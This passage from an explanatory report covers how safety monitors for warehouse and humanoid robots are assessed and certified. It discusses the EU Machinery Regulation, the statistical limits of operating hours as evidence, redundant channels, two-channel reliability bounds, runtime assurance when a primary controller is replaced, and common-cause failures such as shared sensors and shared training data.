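ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress, not to the difficulty of modelling the physical world. Even so, the method is easier to apply in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall, a program that controls which data may pass between computers. Engineers can specify the data a firewall may let through much more completely than they can specify everything a robot might put down in a kitchen.

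## How a monitor is shown to be reliable enough

Before people work beside a robot, someone has to show that its monitor will act when needed. For robots sold in Europe, the rules on this will change on 20 January 2027, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It covers factory robots and warehouse humanoids but not cars or aircraft. It sets out what a manufacturer must achieve and who must check it, but leaves most engineering methods to standards.

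### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The regulation sorts products by who may assess them before sale. Outside assessors are called notified bodies, which are organisations that a member state has authorised to do this work.

| Product | Assessor |
|---|---|
| Safety systems "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", sold separately or built into a machine | A notified body |
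| Devices that detect people, such as laser scanners, and logic units, such as safety PLCs | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Machines on neither list, which appears to include humanoids as a whole | The manufacturer |

The European Union requires outside assessment of learned safety systems because they are data-dependent, opaque, autonomous and connected. It exempts software that cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions. A person detector that is trained once and then frozen could fall between these descriptions, because it no longer evolves but nobody programmed its behaviour line by line. The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". If frozen networks are exempt, a company that builds such a detector into its own robot might be able to assess it alone, which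 would largely defeat the purpose of the rule.

Autonomous mobile machines must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, or carry equipment that detects people and obstacles nearby. Some need both, depending on the risk assessment. Digit 4 works in an enclosed zone, while Agility designed Digit 5 to rely on detection.

Where relevant, these machines also need a supervisory function that lets a person oversee them remotely. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while they can see the working area and the protective devices are operational. If the supervisory function is not active, "the machinery shall not be able to operate." The machine must still perform its safety functions by itself, whatever the supervisor commands. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on a remote supervisor as the only monitor, the way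 Uber relied on its operator.

Two of the general requirements apply directly to earlier cases. A failed wireless connection must not lead to a hazard, as it did when the early Digit lost contact with its external controller. Protective devices must "remain fully effective or give a stop command", so a company that mutes a forklift's sensors would have to explain how the building's cameras keep the protection fully effective.

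The EU's AI Act could have imposed a second set of requirements on AI in machinery. In July 2026 an amending law, the AI omnibus, largely removed this overlap. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves only a few articles of the AI Act directly applicable to machinery. The version published by the Council of the European Union (2026) instead requires the European Commission to add corresponding requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and will include quality management and monitoring after sale.

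*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, explains that a manufacturer will in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two. The practical effect depends on the new requirements the Commission writes. Digit 5's general release, planned for the end of 2027, could come before those requirements. Until then, the regulation's general requirements apply, and manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act where they address the same requirements. According to EUROGIP, harmonised standards on AI for machinery do not exist yet. For balancing robots, *Robotics*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, lists ISO 25785-1 as a planned European standard.

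### What operating hours can prove

The most direct evidence for a monitor would be a long record without dangerous failures. Claims Journal reports more than 65,000 operating hours for Agility's robots but no count of dangerous failures. Suppose there were none. If such failures occur at a constant rate λ (lambda), the chance of seeing none in T hours is:

e^(−λT)

If a monitor runs for T hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/T. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures in T hours is 5%. For 65,000 hours, the bound is 4.6 failures per 100,000 hours, or about one every 22,000 hours. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure, but a rate just below the bound is still possible. PL d requires fewer than one failure per million hours, a limit 46 times lower than this bound.

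Showing that a robot meets PL d by testing alone would take about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years for a single robot running day and night. The 800 Digit 5 robots planned for 2027 could reach that total in about six months if they worked 20 hours a day, but people would be working beside them before their safety had been shown. One dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, and if the safety software changed, the earlier hours might no longer count as evidence.

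A good monitor could also easily fail such a test. If it fails dangerously once in 5 million hours on average, five times better than PL d requires, it still has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 3 million hours.

Digit's hours are even weaker evidence for work among people, because the robots worked behind barriers. Hours without people nearby don't test whether a monitor can detect them, so the number of encounters matters more than the number of hours. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one person in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 encounters without a miss. These encounters also have to resemble those in a real warehouse, so 30,000 approaches by the same few testers in the same yellow vests would not be enough.

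### How certification fills the gap

Certification replaces most of these hours with an argument about the monitor's parts and design. The argument starts with component data, because manufacturers can wear out a part much faster than a robot would. A relay that switches once a second on a test rig completes 10 million operations in under four months. In a robot that stops ten times an hour, the same number would take a million hours.

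Engineers then combine the parts so that a single fault does not disable the stop. Suppose each channel, from the sensor to the brakes, fails dangerously at a rate λ of once in 100,000 hours. With two channels, the stop fails only if the second breaks before anyone has repaired the first. If a technician tests both every T hours, the average rate of double failures is about λ²·T.

| Design | Dangerous failures per hour |
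|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Two channels, tested once a year | 8.8 in 10 million |
| Two channels with self-tests that find 90% of faults | 0.9 in 10 million |
| The same, but 2% of each channel's faults disable both and escape the self-tests | 2.9 in 10 million |

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous faults that the self-tests find. One self-test is a laser scanner's regular check that it can still switch off its output wires. The example assumes that the robot stops as soon as a self-test finds a fault, so only the 10% of dangerous faults that the self-tests miss can stay hidden until the yearly test.

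Engineers check the claimed coverage by fault injection. They cut a wire, connect two others, stop a clock or change a bit in memory, and see whether the robot stops. If the self-tests catch 990 of 1,000 injected faults, the coverage for that sample is 99%.

Redundancy does not protect against a design mistake that both channels share. If a programmer enters a protective distance of 0.2 metres instead of 2, both channels will stop the robot too late from the first day. Assessors therefore also examine the development process, checking, for example, that every requirement has a test and that someone independent has reviewed the code. A careful process makes mistakes less likely, but assessors cannot calculate a failure rate from it.

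These methods suit a safety PLC because its short program has a known correct output for every input and engineers can list the ways its parts fail, neither of which is true of a network that detects people.

| Method | Safety PLC | Network that detects people |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant channels | A worn part in one channel usually leaves the other working | Two copies of the network miss the same person |
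| Self-tests | They can find a stuck output | The processor passes its tests while the network misses someone |
| Component data | Parts wear out at measurable rates | The miss rate depends on lighting, clothing and posture |
| Development process | Engineers can trace each requirement to the code | Training images give only examples of what a person looks like |
| Fault injection | Engineers can list the main faults | Nobody can list every confusing scene |

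The network therefore needs other evidence too. Agility Robotics, which is contributing to the planned specification TS 22440, wants measurements of how well AI safety functions perform and how well they detect their own failures. It also wants companies to monitor deployed systems for unexpected conditions and model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy. The plan is sensible, but this monitoring reveals a weakness only when the robot is already working among people.

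### A monitor that may be perfect

A monitor acts only when the primary controller has made a mistake. The chance that both fail is the product of their failure rates only if the failures are independent. If each misses one person in 1,000, independent misses would coincide once in a million encounters. But people who are hard for one system to detect are often hard for the other. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in bad light, where each system independently misses 10% of people, and neither misses anyone in good light. Each system still misses one person in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters, 100 times as often as if all misses were independent. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, describe it as well known that engineers cannot assume independent failures.

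Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid this problem for a very simple monitor. Their first channel is conventional software that presumably contains faults. Their second is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails when it has to act. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, restate the result:

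chance that both fail ≤ p · q

Here p is the chance that the first channel fails when it has to act, and q is the chance that the second is not perfect. The system cannot fail if the second channel is perfect. The formula treats an imperfect second channel as failing whenever the first does, which is the worst case, so nobody has to estimate how often the same situation makes both fail.

In a robot, the primary controller can serve as the first channel and the monitor as the second. Suppose the primary controller mishandles one encounter in 1,000, and engineers are 99% sure that the monitor's design is perfect. Both then fail in at most one encounter in 100,000, or once every 10,000 hours at ten encounters an hour. To reach one failure in a million hours, the engineers would have to be 99.99% sure, which would be hard for any analysis to justify. They would also have to account for the monitor's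 hardware failures, because a relay wears out even if the design is perfect.

The 1% doubt about the monitor is the chance that its design has a flaw, not the rate at which it fails. Every robot in a fleet runs the same design, so either all the monitors have the flaw or none do. With 10,000 encounters a day across the fleet, the formula gives an average of at most one failure every ten days, but the fleet would actually have up to ten failures a day if the design is flawed and none if it isn't.

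An assessor's estimates of p and q can be linked. For example, an assessor who finds that the developers misunderstood how people move around the robot should lose confidence in both channels. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, three estimates are enough for a cautious bound. A simple way to allow for a shared misunderstanding is to include a probability c that it defeats both channels completely. The bound then becomes c + (1 − c)·p·q. If c is one in 10,000, the result in the example rises from 1 to 11 in 100,000, almost all of it from the shared misunderstanding.

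According to *Developing Confidence in Certain Architectures Through Practical Statistical Reasoning*, the model's calculations assume that the system has at least one guaranteed safe state. A bolted-down arm has one, but a humanoid in mid-stride may not. Adding a learned person detector also doesn't lower the bound, because everyone expects it to miss somebody eventually. That makes q equal to 1, so the bound is the failure rate of the primary controller.

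Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to false activations and apply it to a type of monitored system proposed for aircraft. A reliable primary controller doesn't prevent false activations, because the monitor intervenes when nothing is wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a humanoid's monitor has a flaw that causes a needless stop every 1,000 hours, and that one in 100 of these stops makes the robot fall on someone. On average, this adds one accident per 10 million hours. The same flaw in the monitor of a bolted-down arm would mostly waste time.

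### Replacing the primary controller

Companies that keep improving a learned controller would like to keep the safety argument for the monitor and replace everything else. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, examine when they can. The paper is a theoretical draft with no robot tests. Its guarantee requires four things:

- Before each decision, the monitor works out a set of permitted commands that contains no unsafe one.
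- A command from the primary controller reaches the motors only if it is in this set. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.
- Nothing the primary controller reports can make the monitor permit an unsafe command. The monitor may not, for instance, skip a check because the primary controller is very confident.
- Engineers have shown in advance that permitted commands and the backup controller together keep the robot safe, apart from a small known risk.

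The chance of a safety violation during a run is then at most:

Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η

Γ (gamma) is the chance that the robot's true state ever lies outside the range the monitor considers possible. Each ε (epsilon) is the chance of an error in calculating the permitted set at one step, and η (eta) is the risk left over from the advance analysis. The primary controller does not appear in the formula, so replacing it cannot change the bound. Wan and colleagues recommend calculating the set by a fixed procedure with no random element. If that procedure is correct, every ε is zero.

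Many monitors instead test one proposed command at a time, and Wan and colleagues show with a counterexample that this is not enough. Suppose the test wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe commands, and the primary controller proposes another command after each rejection. If all its proposals are unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the chance that one gets through within k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. If the errors all had the same cause, repeated attempts would add no risk, but an engineer cannot assume this. A new primary controller that proposes more alternatives can therefore make an unchanged monitor less safe.

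The guarantee also depends on what the monitor can observe. Suppose a person may be standing behind a rack, where driving on at full speed would be dangerous. Wan and colleagues prove that every monitor must satisfy:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the chance that the monitor permits full speed when someone is in the aisle, and β is the chance that it forbids full speed when the aisle is empty. δ measures how well the sensors can tell the two situations apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the readings are identical in both situations (δ = 0) and the monitor permits full speed in 95% of empty aisles, it must also permit it at least 95% of the time when a person is hidden there. A ceiling camera that raises δ to 0.9 lowers this minimum to 5%. A cleverer algorithm using the same readings cannot get below the minimum.

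Even without a way to tell whether someone is there, the robot can still be safe if a fence keeps people out, if it moves slowly enough to be safe either way, or if it switches to a backup controller.

A company can therefore replace the primary controller freely under these conditions, but they are hard to meet. Wan and colleagues analyse a single monitor between the primary controller and the motors, and say that several monitors on separate channels would need a new analysis. Many robots have more than one monitor. On a humanoid, the balance controller may also have to carry out the stop, so replacing it changes the backup and therefore the safety argument.

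A company that replaces the primary controller without checking the new one cannot use the old controller's good record in its safety argument. In the earlier example, the bound of one failure in 100,000 encounters depended on the primary controller mishandling only one in 1,000. If the company may install any controller, the engineer has to assume that it mishandles every encounter, and the bound rises to one in 100.

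For changes after sale, the Machinery Regulation requires the original risk assessment to cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees. An unforeseen change that raises the risk can count as a substantial modification if it requires new protective devices or further measures to keep the machine stable. Whoever makes a substantial modification must carry out a new conformity assessment. A new walking controller could well affect a humanoid's stability, even if the monitor stays the same.

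### Faults that disable both

A careful safety argument has to identify everything the monitor shares with the primary controller. Recent evidence on common cause failures consists mostly of design choices and a few limited tests, and there is little data on how often both systems fail together.

Shared sensors are probably the most important case for a robot among people. The rules that Bansal and colleagues proposed in 2026 allow the monitor and the obstacle detector to use the same camera, but their simulations did not test a failure of that camera. Adding a different type of sensor, such as lidar, reduces the risk, though a rack can hide a person from both sensors.

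Power and clocks are easier to separate, and NVIDIA's 2026 safety island has its own. Engineers can check the power supplies by cutting each one in turn and seeing whether the robot still reaches a safe state.

A clock shared by the monitor and the main controller can cause a less obvious failure. If the clock stops, an old sensor reading may still look current to both systems, and a timer meant to detect the delay may stop too. A timer on an independent clock can stop the robot if messages stop arriving, and fault injection can test whether it does.

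Shared training data is the hardest common cause to find. Two networks trained without images of a certain kind of clothing may both miss a worker who wears it, even when they run on separate computers with separate cameras. The 2025 tests of RoboGuard had a similar weakness, because the planner and the rule writer were the same language model. Training the monitor on different data would help, but the two datasets could still lack the same unusual cases. The most useful test would run both systems on the same difficult scenes and count how often both miss the same person. Separate miss rates do not give this number, as the example with bad light shows.

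A humanoid's safety monitor cannot be fully separate from the system it monitors, because the robot uses the same legs to walk and to stop upright. If a knee motor fails in mid-stride, a second computer with its own camera, battery and clock can detect the fall but may be unable to prevent it.
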